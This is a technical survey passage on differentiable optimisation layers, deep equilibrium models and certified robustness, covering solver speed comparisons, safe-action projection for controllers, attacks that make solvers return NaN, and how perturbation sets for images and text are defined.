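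In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) trained SATNet without the labels. They first grouped the digit pictures by appearance, which an existing method can do with 95% accuracy. The system then learnt the rules of Sudoku together with the digit that each group represented, and solved 64.8% of visual puzzles. SATNet can learn rules from symbols, but it needed a separate method to learn what the pictures meant. Topan and colleagues also point out that if the inputs have labels, a differentiable layer may offer no advantage, since some non-differentiable methods learn logical constraints better.

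### Equilibrium models

Implicit differentiation also works for layers that do not minimise anything. In a deep equilibrium model, the output is a fixed point, a z that satisfies

z = f(z, x),

where x is the input and f is a small network. Magoon, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers*, note that one can regard such a model as an infinitely deep network, because applying f over and over is like passing through endless copies of the same layer.

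For example, let f(z, x) = 0.5z + x. Starting from zero, repeated application gives x, 1.5x, 1.75x and so on, approaching the fixed point z = 2x. Differentiating z = 0.5z + x gives dz = 0.5 dz + dx, so dz/dx = 2, without backpropagating through any of the repetitions. With many variables, the same step gives the linear system

(I − ∂f/∂z) dz = (∂f/∂x) dx.

If the factor were 2 instead of 0.5, the values would grow without limit as the step is repeated, although a fixed point would still exist at z = −x. Designers therefore have to ensure that a fixed point exists and that their method can find it.

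The solution of an optimisation layer is a fixed point too. In the earlier example with z ≤ 1, taking a gradient step from the solution and capping the result at 1 gives the same point. An equilibrium model is more general, but the fixed-point condition alone does not guarantee that its output satisfies any useful constraint.

### Larger problems

Much of the later work separates finding the solution from differentiating it, so that a layer can use the best available solver. Magoon and colleagues do this by checking which inequalities bind at the solution. Their software, dQP, deletes the slack inequalities, because they don't affect how the solution responds to small changes in the problem. It treats the rest as equalities, because a binding inequality with a positive multiplier acts like one. This leaves a smaller, symmetric linear system. dQP needs only the solution itself and works with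 more than 15 solvers.

*A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (Linghu, Liu and Deng, 2026) replaces the constraints with steep, smooth penalties, but only in the backward pass. Its method, dXPP, solves a linear system with one unknown per variable and none for the multipliers. The derivative is slightly inexact. In the example at y = 2, the paper's settings give a derivative of about 0.0000004 instead of 0. On random problems with 5,000 variables, dXPP's gradients differed from dQP's by about 0.05%.

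The table gives their times for a forward and backward pass on one task, finding the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

| Variables | OptNet | dQP | dXPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.29 s | 0.009 s | 0.008 s |
| 10,000 | 34.1 s | 0.057 s | 0.046 s |
| 1,000,000 | no result | 6.10 s | 5.21 s |

CVXPYLayers, the software of Agrawal and colleagues, produced no results above 100 variables on this task.

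Most of the improvement over OptNet comes from the forward pass. dQP and dXPP both call Gurobi, which exploits sparsity (most matrix entries being zero), while OptNet's solver treats every entry as potentially non-zero. The practical limit has therefore risen from about a thousand variables to a million only for problems with a very simple structure, because with a million variables and a completely general Q, Q alone would have a trillion entries.

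The ranking also depends on the problem. Linghu and colleagues trained a model to predict the returns of seven funds through a layer that planned investments up to 200 periods ahead, with 1,400 portfolio weights in total. Many weights in such problems are exactly at their limits, sometimes with a multiplier of zero, as at y = 1 in the earlier example. These cases have measure zero in theory, but in practice they can make the KKT system unstable or impossible to solve. Linghu and colleagues therefore used slower but more stable dense calculations for dQP and dXPP. A pass through the training data took an average of 0.98 seconds with dXPP, 11.0 with OptNet and 40.1 with dQP.

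Solvers for cone programmes have improved as well. Healey, Nobel and Boyd (2025), in *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program*, extended the earlier derivative formulas to cone programmes with a quadratic objective, so the software no longer has to rewrite the quadratic part as a constraint. Their implementation runs on graphics processors, which are faster for larger problems. Zhao, Zaretskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)*, built differentiation into a graphics-processor solver at NVIDIA. After the initial set-up, a forward and backward pass was 17 to 30 times as fast as with CVXPYLayers for portfolios of 1,000 assets, and 101 to 137 times as fast for 5,000 assets. Zhao and colleagues limit these claims to one family of portfolio problems and did not test whether the faster layer leads to better investments.

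### Many problems at once

Robotics usually requires solving thousands of small optimisation problems rather than one large one. As recently as December 2025, *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* compared two new layers with five existing ones only on CPUs, because GPU solvers that could handle batches of problems were lacking.

*CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a solver, which handles up to 16,384 quadratic programmes together. The solver stops work on each problem once it is solved, and keeps all the data on the graphics processor. On the largest batches it was up to 18.8 times as fast as Moreau, another graphics-processor solver, and up to 4.26 times as fast as a good solver running on eight ordinary processor cores. On small batches the ordinary processor was faster.

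Song and colleagues also used the layer to train a controller for a small quadrotor drone. The controller repeatedly plans the next second of flight by solving a quadratic programme, and training adjusts how much weight the plan gives to errors in position, speed and angle. Each training step simulated 256 flights and solved 10,240 problems. The forward solves took 0.91 seconds, or about 11,000 problems per second, compared with about 700 per second for OptNet in 2017, though the hardware and problems differ, so the comparison is rough. A whole training step took 1.24 seconds, compared with 5.72 for QPAX (an earlier batch solver) and 10.21 for Moreau. Training reduced the drone's typical position error in simulation from 187 to 55 millimetres with every solver tested.

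*Differentiable Optimization-Based Modeling for Machine Learning* (2019), Amos's doctoral thesis under Kolter, was an early application of these layers to planning and control. A newer use is to help solve harder optimisation problems. *Learning to Solve Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming with Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers and the constraints may be nonlinear. The network refines a proposed answer through a chain of quadratic layers, each solving a simplified version of the problem around the current answer. A small network learns how to simplify the problem and how far to move at each step.

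This design also deals with a weakness of constrained layers. If earlier layers produce contradictory constraints, the quadratic programme has no solution and the layer has no output. The refinement layers avoid this by penalising violations instead of forbidding them, so a solution always exists. Song and colleagues do the same for the drone's tilt and speed of rotation, while keeping the limits on its rotors strict. However, a layer built this way no longer guarantees that the softened constraints hold.

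## Whether optimisation layers make a network robust

A network whose outputs always obey a constraint need not be robust, and a robust network need not obey the constraint.

Consider a layer that divides money between two funds. It maximises the predicted return minus a small penalty for risk,

r₁z₁ + r₂z₂ − ½ρ(z₁² + z₂²),

where the shares z₁ and z₂ must add up to 1 and neither may be negative. The solution is z₁ = ½ + (r₁ − r₂)/(2ρ), capped at 0 and 1. Suppose ρ is 0.001 and the earlier layers predict returns of 5.1% and 5.0%. The layer then puts all the money into the first fund. If an attacker's small change to the input makes the two predictions swap, all the money moves to the second fund. Both portfolios satisfy the constraints exactly. By contrast, a network that answers (0.7, 0.7) to every input is perfectly stable, but its shares always add up to 1.4.

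A layer's stability depends on which parts of its problem the input can change. If only the vector q of a quadratic programme varies, the solution moves at most 1/λ times as far as q does, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. In the fund example λ equals ρ, so the factor is 1,000, and the swap moves the solution by that full factor. If Q is the identity matrix, the factor is 1 and the layer finds the permitted point nearest to −q. Projecting onto a fixed convex set never increases the distance between two points. A projection at the end of a network therefore preserves any Lipschitz bound that the earlier layers have, but it cannot provide one if they have none.

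### Projecting actions onto a safe set

A well-chosen constraint can provide another kind of robustness. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, used a projection layer to keep a machine stable while unknown forces disturb it. Their network reads the machine's state x, such as its position and speed, and outputs an action u. The state changes according to

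dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖,

where w is the disturbance. It can be anything within the limit, including an error in the model, so the equation also covers many nonlinear systems.

Classical robust control looks for a linear rule u = Kx and a matrix P such that the energy-like quantity V = xᵀPx shrinks at a chosen rate whatever the disturbance. Such rules are safe but often perform poorly in ordinary conditions. Donti and colleagues kept P and let a neural network choose the action. For each state, they defined a safe set of actions for which

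dV/dt ≤ −αV

holds even under the worst permitted disturbance. This set is convex, and it is never empty because it contains Kx. The last layer replaces the network's proposed action with the nearest one in the set.

Suppose the state is a single number x with dx/dt = x + u + w, the disturbance w is at most half the size of x, V is x² and α is 1. In the worst case dV/dt is 3x² + 2xu, so for positive x the safe actions satisfy u ≤ −2x. At x = 1, the layer changes a proposed action of −1.5 to −2 but leaves −3 alone. When the limit on the disturbance does not depend on the action, as here, a single ReLU can compute the projection. Otherwise the layer runs a small solver and uses implicit differentiation. The safety condition holds during and after training, which matters if a machine has to learn by acting.

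Donti and colleagues tested this in five simulations, including balancing a pole on a cart, flying a quadrotor in two dimensions and stabilising a small electricity grid. The table shows the average cost over 50 runs, first under ordinary disturbances and then under disturbances chosen to harm the controller being tested. They trained both networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

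| Setting | Network alone | Robust linear rule | Network with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic system, D = 0 | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Synthetic system, D ≠ 0 | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Pole on a cart | 7.2 / 172.1 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Electricity grid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

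The network with the projection never became unstable, and it always performed better than the linear rule in ordinary conditions. A network trained against an adversary but without a projection became unstable in both synthetic systems.

But stability does not guarantee a low cost. Under the worst disturbances on the electricity grid, the projected network's cost was nine times that of the linear rule. The guarantee also depends on the assumed limits on the disturbance. For the cart and the quadrotor, these limits hold only near the balanced position, so every run started in a region from which the controller provably keeps the system within that range.

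Many hard constraints guarantee less than this. The drone controller of Song and colleagues, described in the previous section, keeps the drone within its rotor limits, but a drone within those limits can still crash.

The theorem also assumes that the network receives the true state. In the one-number example, suppose the state is 1 but an attacker makes the sensor report 0.5. The layer then accepts an action of −1, and a disturbance of 0.5 pushes the state further from zero. The action satisfies the constraint for the reported state but not for the true one. Protecting against false readings would require a guarantee about changes to the network's input.

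### Monotone equilibrium networks

Kolter's group proved such a guarantee for some equilibrium models, whose output is the solution of a fixed-point equation. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, studied equations of the form

z = relu(Wz + Ux + b).

They required that, for some m above zero, v · (I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for every vector v. To make sure that training preserves this property, they wrote W as

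W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and let training adjust A and B freely. The part B − Bᵀ contributes nothing to v · Wv, for the same reason as in the Cayley transform, and −AᵀA can only reduce it.

This condition limits how far the output can move. Suppose that changing the input by Δx changes the solution by Δz, so that the numbers entering the ReLUs change by WΔz + UΔx. Each ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and no further, which implies that

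‖Δz‖² ≤ Δz · (WΔz + UΔx), and therefore Δz · (I − W)Δz ≤ Δz · UΔx.

The left side of the last inequality is at least m‖Δz‖². The right side is at most ‖U‖ ‖Δz‖ ‖Δx‖, where ‖U‖ is the largest singular value of U. Dividing by m‖Δz‖ gives

‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m) ‖Δx‖.

The layer's Lipschitz constant is thus at most ‖U‖/m. Setting Δx to zero also shows that the equation has at most one solution. Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter derived bounds of this kind in *Estimating Lipschitz constants of monotone deep equilibrium models*. They found them small compared with the bounds for similar ordinary networks, which become looser with depth.

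The equation z = relu(−3z + x) with x = 4 has the solution z = 1, but applying the formula repeatedly from zero gives 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. A solver that adds three quarters of the old value to one quarter of the new one reaches 1 in a single step. Here m is 4, so the bound is 1/4, which is exact because z = x/4 for every positive x.

This constant, combined with a bound on the output layer, gives the same kind of ℓ2 certificate as in other Lipschitz networks. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) constructs the weights so that the whole network satisfies a chosen constant. Havens, Araujo and colleagues later proved in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* that several ordinary 1-Lipschitz designs, including AOL, are special cases of these networks with the same constant. One can therefore train an ordinary Lipschitz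 network, rewrite it as an equilibrium network and continue training. Havens and colleagues report that this improves certified accuracy, though they describe training equilibrium models with reasonable certified robustness as a largely open problem.

Some Lipschitz bounds for equilibrium models don't limit how sensitive the solution is to the input. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) limits how strongly the right-hand side of the equilibrium equation responds to the solution z, which helps the solver converge. In z = relu(−0.5z + 100x), the Lipschitz constant with respect to z is 0.5, but for positive x the solution changes about 67 times as fast as the input.

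### Certified accuracy with interval bounds

For ℓ∞ changes, Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, found a way to compute interval bounds for an equilibrium layer by solving another fixed-point equation. Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, used the same idea. Let W₊ contain the positive entries of W and W₋ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, and suppose that Ux + b lies between c and d. The lower limit ℓ and upper limit u of z then satisfy

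ℓ = relu(W₊ℓ + W₋u + c) and u = relu(W₊u + W₋ℓ + d).

Li, Wang and Lin showed that these equations have a unique solution if the largest singular values of W and |W| are both below 1. This condition rules out the earlier example with W = −3, which the monotone condition allows.

The bounds can also be loose. If z = relu(−0.5z + x) and x lies between 1 and 2, then z = x/1.5 and its true range is 0.67 to 1.33. The interval equations give limits of 0 and 2, a range three times as wide, because they allow the z on each side to take different values. The Lipschitz bound gives the correct width in this case.

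The table compares *CerDEQ* with ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with results averaged over five training runs. All the networks were trained with an interval-based method for 200 passes through the data. CNN-7, a plain seven-layer network, had as many parameters as *CerDEQ*.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 48.28% | 34.42% |
| WideResNet | 48.05% | 34.09% |
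| CerDEQ | 49.66% | 35.02% |

Li, Wang and Lin attribute the improvement to interval bounds, which widen with every layer of an ordinary network but level off in the equilibrium network as the solver approaches the solution. But the advantage depended on an extra step that keeps W nearly orthogonal. In shorter training runs, equilibrium networks without this step had a certified accuracy of 30.2% or 31.3%, depending on how the researchers limited the weights, compared with 31.2% for CNN-7 and 32.8% for *CerDEQ*. Wei and Kolter's network reached 33.1% after 280 passes, and they describe it as comparable in robustness to ordinary networks of similar size.

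On TinyImageNet at 8/255, *CerDEQ* reports an improvement of almost 20% over an ordinary network. This is a relative gain, with certified accuracy rising from 4.56% to 5.55%, or about one percentage point.

Ordinary networks have since caught up. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the standard MTL-IBP network from the 2026 competition beats *CerDEQ*'s average by about half a point in certified accuracy and more than seven points in clean accuracy. Part of this progress comes from newer training methods and a stronger verifier, which might also help equilibrium networks.

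### Inputs that leave the solver without an answer

Monotone equilibrium networks always have a solution because of how their weights are constructed, but a general optimisation layer may not. For example, a layer might minimise ½z² subject to az = 1, where the earlier layers compute a from the input. This problem has no solution when a = 0. Otherwise, the only permitted value is z = 1/a, which is 100 when a is 0.01 and 1,000 when a is 0.001. A small change in a can therefore change the output enormously when a is near zero, even though the output still satisfies the constraint.

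Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, searched for inputs that cause this kind of failure. They considered layers with constraints Az = b, where the matrix A depends on the input. If A is singular, or close enough to singular for rounding to matter, the solver can return NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. The attacker knows the network's weights and uses gradients to find such an input.

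The attack has three versions. The simplest chooses a target matrix with a row or column of zeros and adjusts the input until the network produces it. It succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on two synthetic problems, a picture-based Sudoku variant and a speed planner for a self-driving car. For the car, the attacker could alter only the picture of a traffic sign. Another version aims for the nearest singular matrix, which should be easier to reach. It succeeded in at most 7% of trials because rounding errors usually left the result slightly non-singular. The last version, which directly increases the condition number defined below, had mixed results.

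The attacker in these tests may use inputs far from ordinary ones, although some of the pictures found do look like the originals. The attack works only when the constraints vary with the input, so it fails on Amos and Kolter's ordinary Sudoku network, whose constraints are fixed after training. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues argue that a fixed fallback action would not solve the problem for the car, because the safest response on a motorway depends on the surrounding traffic.

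Their defence limits the condition number of A, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Before calling the solver, the layer replaces any singular value smaller than σ_max/B with σ_max/B, where σ_max is the largest singular value and B is a chosen bound. No attack succeeded against the defended networks for any of the four values of B tested. The defence improved average accuracy on the Sudoku variant from 91% to between 93% and 96%, but it increased the test loss on the synthetic problem with a square matrix for three of the four values.

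To prevent the failure, the defence may have to change the constraints. Suppose they are z₁ = 1 and az₂ = 1, so A is diagonal with entries 1 and a. If a is 0.001 and B is 100, the layer replaces a with 0.01 and returns z₂ = 100 instead of 1,000. This violates the original constraint, because az₂ is now 0.1 rather than 1. The output also remains unstable. If a falls from 0.001 to −0.001, the replacement falls from 0.01 to −0.01 and z₂ jumps from 100 to −100.

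The defence does not help with the single constraint az = 1, because a one-entry matrix has only one singular value and its condition number is therefore 1 whenever a is not zero. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues prove more generally that a solution can be arbitrarily large even when A is well-conditioned. They also found edge cases in popular solvers that can produce wrong answers or break the constraints, so the layer's guarantee depends on the solver's code as well as the mathematics.

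### Small changes that move the minimum

A solver can be vulnerable even when its problem always has a solution. Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*, attacked stand-alone optimisers that contain no neural network and have learnt nothing from data. Most such solvers consist of differentiable steps, so an attacker can use gradients, as with a neural network.

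In the simplest case, the optimiser finds the s that minimises ‖x − As‖², where x is a measurement. Changing x by a distance ε can move the solution by up to ε divided by A's smallest singular value. If that value is 0.01, the solution can move a hundred times as far as the measurement. An attack that changes x moves the problem's minimum, so a more accurate solver would not correct the error.

Sofer and colleagues demonstrated this on three tasks. The first was to recover a list of 1,500 numbers, all but five of them zero, from 256 noisy measurements. Changing each measurement by at most 0.025 was almost invisible but substantially changed the answer. The second was to separate a person's expressions from the rest of the face, and an attack blurred the eyes and mouth. The third was to direct radio signals to four receivers, and one attack reduced the data rate as much as raising the noise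 power by over 50% would have.

Unrolling a solver and training its steps can increase or reduce its sensitivity to attack. On the recovery task, ordinary training made a five-step version of one algorithm more sensitive than the original, but made a different algorithm less sensitive. Adversarial training made both more robust and slightly reduced their accuracy on unaltered measurements. This robustness is empirical, although Sofer and colleagues also derived Lipschitz bounds for optimisers that run for a fixed number of steps.

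### Scheduling a power grid against outages

Combining adversarial training with implicit differentiation can also protect a plan instead of a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Donti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) used both to schedule electricity generation so that the grid would cope with up to three simultaneous failures. The test grid had 4,622 nodes and a total of 6,133 lines and generators that could fail, giving more than 38 billion possible combinations of three failures.

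Their method treats the schedule as the variables a trainer adjusts and the failures as the attack. To use gradients, it allows partial failures, such as a line losing 40% of its capacity, as long as the fractions add up to no more than three. At each step, the program solves the power flow equations, differentiates the solution to find a more damaging set of failures, and adjusts the schedule in response. A step takes about as long for three failures as for one, and the whole calculation took 21 minutes on a laptop.

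The table shows how many violations of the grid's operating limits the researchers found in a sample of cases. They compared their schedule with one that ignores outages and one from PowerModels, a program that plans for single failures.

| Simultaneous failures | Cases tested | Ignoring outages | PowerModels | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,133 | 59 | 37 | 36 |
| 2 | 359,712 | 10,572 | 4,005 | 3,580 |
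| 3 | 428,730 | 4,086 | 5,391 | 1,122 |

The improvement is large for three failures, but the method gives no guarantee for the billions of combinations that the researchers did not test. Its schedule still led to 1,122 violations, 191 of which did not occur with the schedule that ignored outages. Complete security is probably impossible, because three failures can often cut off part of the grid that cannot supply itself. Donti, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that ideas from neural network verification could help researchers check such schedules with less computation.

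### Verifying a network that contains a solver

Whether a verifier can handle an optimisation layer depends mainly on which parts of the problem vary with the input. If Q, A and G in a quadratic layer are fixed after training and only q, b and h vary, the KKT conditions are linear, except for the rule that each inequality either binds or has a multiplier of zero. In principle, an exact verifier could split on these two cases as it splits on whether a ReLU is on or off.

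Monotone equilibrium networks pose a similar problem, and researchers have built verifiers for them. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) notes that the usual verification tools do not apply directly to these networks. It expresses the network's equilibrium through polynomial conditions and bounds its output with semidefinite programmes. The resulting Lipschitz bounds were consistently tighter than those of an earlier method, especially for ℓ∞ changes. *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes the existing methods as either imprecise or too slow for larger networks, and presents what it calls the first verifier to avoid both problems.

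A constraint matrix that depends on the input is much harder to handle, because the conditions then contain products of unknowns and a finite bound may not exist. In the example with az = 1, if the perturbation set allows a to range from −0.01 to 0.01, the solutions can be arbitrarily large. A verifier would first have to prove that A stays safely away from singular matrices throughout the set. The certificates for equilibrium networks do not address this problem, because those networks are designed to avoid it.

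One alternative is to unroll the solver for a fixed number of steps and verify the result as an ordinary network, if the verifier supports every operation. The certificate would then cover the output the program actually computes, but a solver that stops early may not satisfy the constraints exactly.

Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty because it only needs to run the model. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) was the first to apply it to equilibrium models, on the grounds that interval and Lipschitz certificates are conservative and cover only particular designs. It found that the standard procedure requires an extremely large amount of computation for these models, because they must solve their equation again for every noisy copy of the input. Quadratic layers have the same drawback. At OptNet's 2017 speed of about 700 problems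 per second, the layer alone would need more than two minutes to process 100,000 copies of one input. The standard certificate also applies only to classification, whereas many optimisation layers produce a portfolio, a schedule or a steering command.

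## Which changes to an input a guarantee should cover

A certificate is a proof about a perturbation set, so its value depends on what the set contains. Ideally, the set would contain every altered input that should get the same answer as the original, and nothing else. Brau and colleagues point out that defining robustness requires choosing a distance to measure how small a change is. An attacker can still use any harmless changes that the set leaves out, and if the set includes changes that alter the correct answer, the certificate proves that the network's answer stays the same when it should change.

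### Glasses, shifted pictures and missing strokes

A norm ball can exclude changes that a guarantee should cover and include changes that it shouldn't. For example, researchers have fooled face recognition systems with specially printed glasses. If the frames change some colour values by half of their range, an ℓ∞ ball needs a radius ε of at least 0.5 to include the picture with the glasses. But a ball of that radius around any photograph also includes a plain grey rectangle, because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. A larger ε therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the balls around two people's photographs would both contain the rectangle, and no classifier could be constant on each ball and still tell the two people apart.

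Small camera movements cause a similar problem. If a CIFAR-sized picture that is black on the left and white on the right shifts by one pixel, few viewers would notice. Only one column changes, but all 96 of its colour values move from one extreme to the other, so the Euclidean length of the change is √96, or about 9.8. That is almost twenty times the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 used in many experiments.

A ball can also include changes that should alter the label. On MNIST, an ℓ2 ball of radius 3 includes every image made by switching nine pixels between black and white. If a particular 7 differs from a 1 only by a nine-pixel stroke, a certificate at that radius proves that the classifier gives both images the same label, which must be wrong for one of them.

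Wong and Kolter's 2018 paper mentions attacks that used physical objects, rotation and scaling, although its guarantee covers only norm balls. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) says that a significant gap remained between real-world changes and the sets that defences typically covered.

### The objection from real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on small perturbations did not address any real security problem. Their starting premise is that a claim about security needs a realistic account of what the attacker can do. They describe five possibilities:

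- **Indistinguishable change:** the attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- **Content-preserving change:** the alteration may be obvious as long as the content survives. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because their viewers don't mind.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine, such as a face in a disguise that the guards won't notice.
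- **Content-constrained input:** the input must carry a payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email or a working piece of malware.
- **Unconstrained input:** anything is allowed, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

The next premise is that norm balls correspond, at best, to indistinguishable changes. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may move it by at most ε. They searched for a real product or service whose attackers would have to stay within such a limit, and found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, but if a subtle change fails, they can try a more visible one or start from a different input.

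They also argue that norms are a poor measure of how visible a change is. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change in any of the usual norms, while two pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look completely different. They also argue that attackers prefer the easiest method. Anyone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Someone trying to pass a guarded checkpoint as another person would do better with a disguise that fools both the guard and the camera than with glasses that fool only the camera.

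Gilmer and colleagues conclude from these premises that the usual rules do not capture real security concerns. They doubt that a stop sign classifier is better if it resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. Certified training does increase mistakes on ordinary inputs, especially at large radii. Certified accuracy is also an average over randomly chosen inputs. If it is 66%, an attacker who can choose the starting picture needs only one suitable picture from the other 34%.

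The premise about real attackers is the most open to dispute, because it rests on a 2018 search that found no good example, and finding one would weaken it. The argument also applies only to security, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations.

Norm balls are also useful as a minimal test. Any sensible set of content-preserving changes to a photograph includes a small norm ball around it, so a counterexample inside the ball also disproves robustness over the larger set, although a proof for the ball does not establish it. The mathematics developed for norm balls is useful for other sets too, because verifiers and smoothing need a ball or a box in some space, but the coordinates of that space don't have to be pixels.

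### Perturbation sets learnt from examples

Nobody can write an equation for all the ways in which fog may alter a photograph, but it is possible to collect pairs of pictures with and without fog. Wong and Kolter used such pairs to train a generator g, which takes a picture x and a list of numbers z and returns an altered picture. The perturbation set is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

an ordinary ℓ2 ball of codes z that the generator turns into pictures.

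The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder network compresses the difference between an original picture and its altered version into a code, and the generator learns to reproduce the altered picture from the original and the code. A further term in the training loss keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution that depends only on the original, so that typical alterations have codes near the centre.

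Wong and Kolter proposed that a good set should contain a close approximation of each real altered picture, and that random samples from it should resemble real alterations. They proved that good enough training ensures both. The approximations still had an average error of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 test pictures altered by twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption. If this is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical colour value is wrong by about 0.07, more than twice 8/255.

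The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained in different ways. "New corruptions" are three kinds absent from training. The last two columns give accuracy under attacks that search the learnt set for the most damaging code. Half of the corrupted pictures have codes within the radius of 3.9, and three quarters have codes within 10.2.

| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | New corruptions | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
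|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 ball of pixels | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| Corrupted pictures added | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Adversarial, learnt set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Adversarial training on a norm ball helped considerably against corruptions, even though the network had seen none during training. This supports using norm balls as a minimal test. But it helped only a little at the larger radius (random guessing would score 10%), and training on the learnt set worked much better.

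Wong and Kolter did the same for lighting, using a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Their classifiers identified the material at each point of a scene. At the largest radius, a network adversarially trained on the learnt set had 35.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 27.1% for a network trained directly on the photographs. Its accuracy on ordinary changes of lighting was lower, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%.

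These accuracies are empirical, but Wong and Kolter also obtained certificates by applying randomised smoothing to the codes. These certificates cover the pictures the generator can produce. A real foggy photograph may lie slightly outside that set, and a new kind of attack may lie far outside it. To cover printed glasses, someone would first have to collect pictures of people wearing them.

### Slanted digits and moving cameras

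A generator is a neural network, so a verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as one larger network whose input includes the code. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that does this with a generator that slants handwritten digits. The verifier must prove that the classifier recognises every digit the generator can make from a given picture and a ball of codes. Six tools solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Existing verifiers can therefore handle a perturbation set that has no simple description in terms of pixels, at least for small pictures.

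The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movement, using networks that recognise 20 kinds of indoor object. It uses a detailed three-dimensional scan to compute what a camera would see as it moved forwards or turned. The lowest and highest values of each pixel during the movement set the limits for that pixel, and the verifier considers every image within these limits. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

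The box contains every picture the camera could take during the movement, so a proof covers all of them. Because the box lets each pixel vary independently, it also contains many pictures that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may be an impossible view. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering a single degree of rotation with intervals of that size would take 2,000 proofs.

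### What counts as a small change to a sentence

The set of allowed changes is harder to define for text because text consists of discrete symbols. Adding 0.01 to a word is meaningless, and ℓ2 distance is undefined between sentences of different lengths, so researchers have mostly used three other kinds of set.

Word substitution lets the attacker replace each word with any entry from a list, usually of synonyms. With five alternatives for each of 20 words, there are 6²⁰ possible sentences, or about 4 quadrillion. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of characters or words that turns one text into another. The third option uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a sentence's meaning. It takes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several versions of a sentence.

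The table applies these definitions to the sentence "This drug is not safe for children".

| Perturbation set | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | "This medicine is not safe for kids" | "This drug is not at all safe for children" |
| Edit distance of one character | "This drug is now safe for children" | "This medicine is not safe for kids" |
| Box around embeddings | Every point in the box, even if no sentence has that embedding | Any rewording whose embedding falls outside the box |

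Changing one character turns "not" into "now" and reverses a sentence's meaning. Even an edit-distance ball of radius one therefore includes a sentence that a medical safety filter should treat differently, but it leaves out harmless rewordings that change more characters. A good synonym list wouldn't allow "now" to replace "not", but it can't cover added or deleted words.

Whether this is a problem depends on the classifier's task. A program that sorts texts by topic should file both versions under medicine, so a certificate that covers both is useful. For a program that checks medical advice, the same certificate would prove that it misclassifies one of the versions. The right perturbation set therefore depends on the task as well as the input.

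### Lipschitz bounds for edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) extended Lipschitz certificates to text. Its method, LipsLev, applies to convolutional classifiers and bounds how much each layer's output can change per edit. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that training divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. If one edit can change the margin by at most 1, a margin of 2.5 guarantees the prediction against any two edits.

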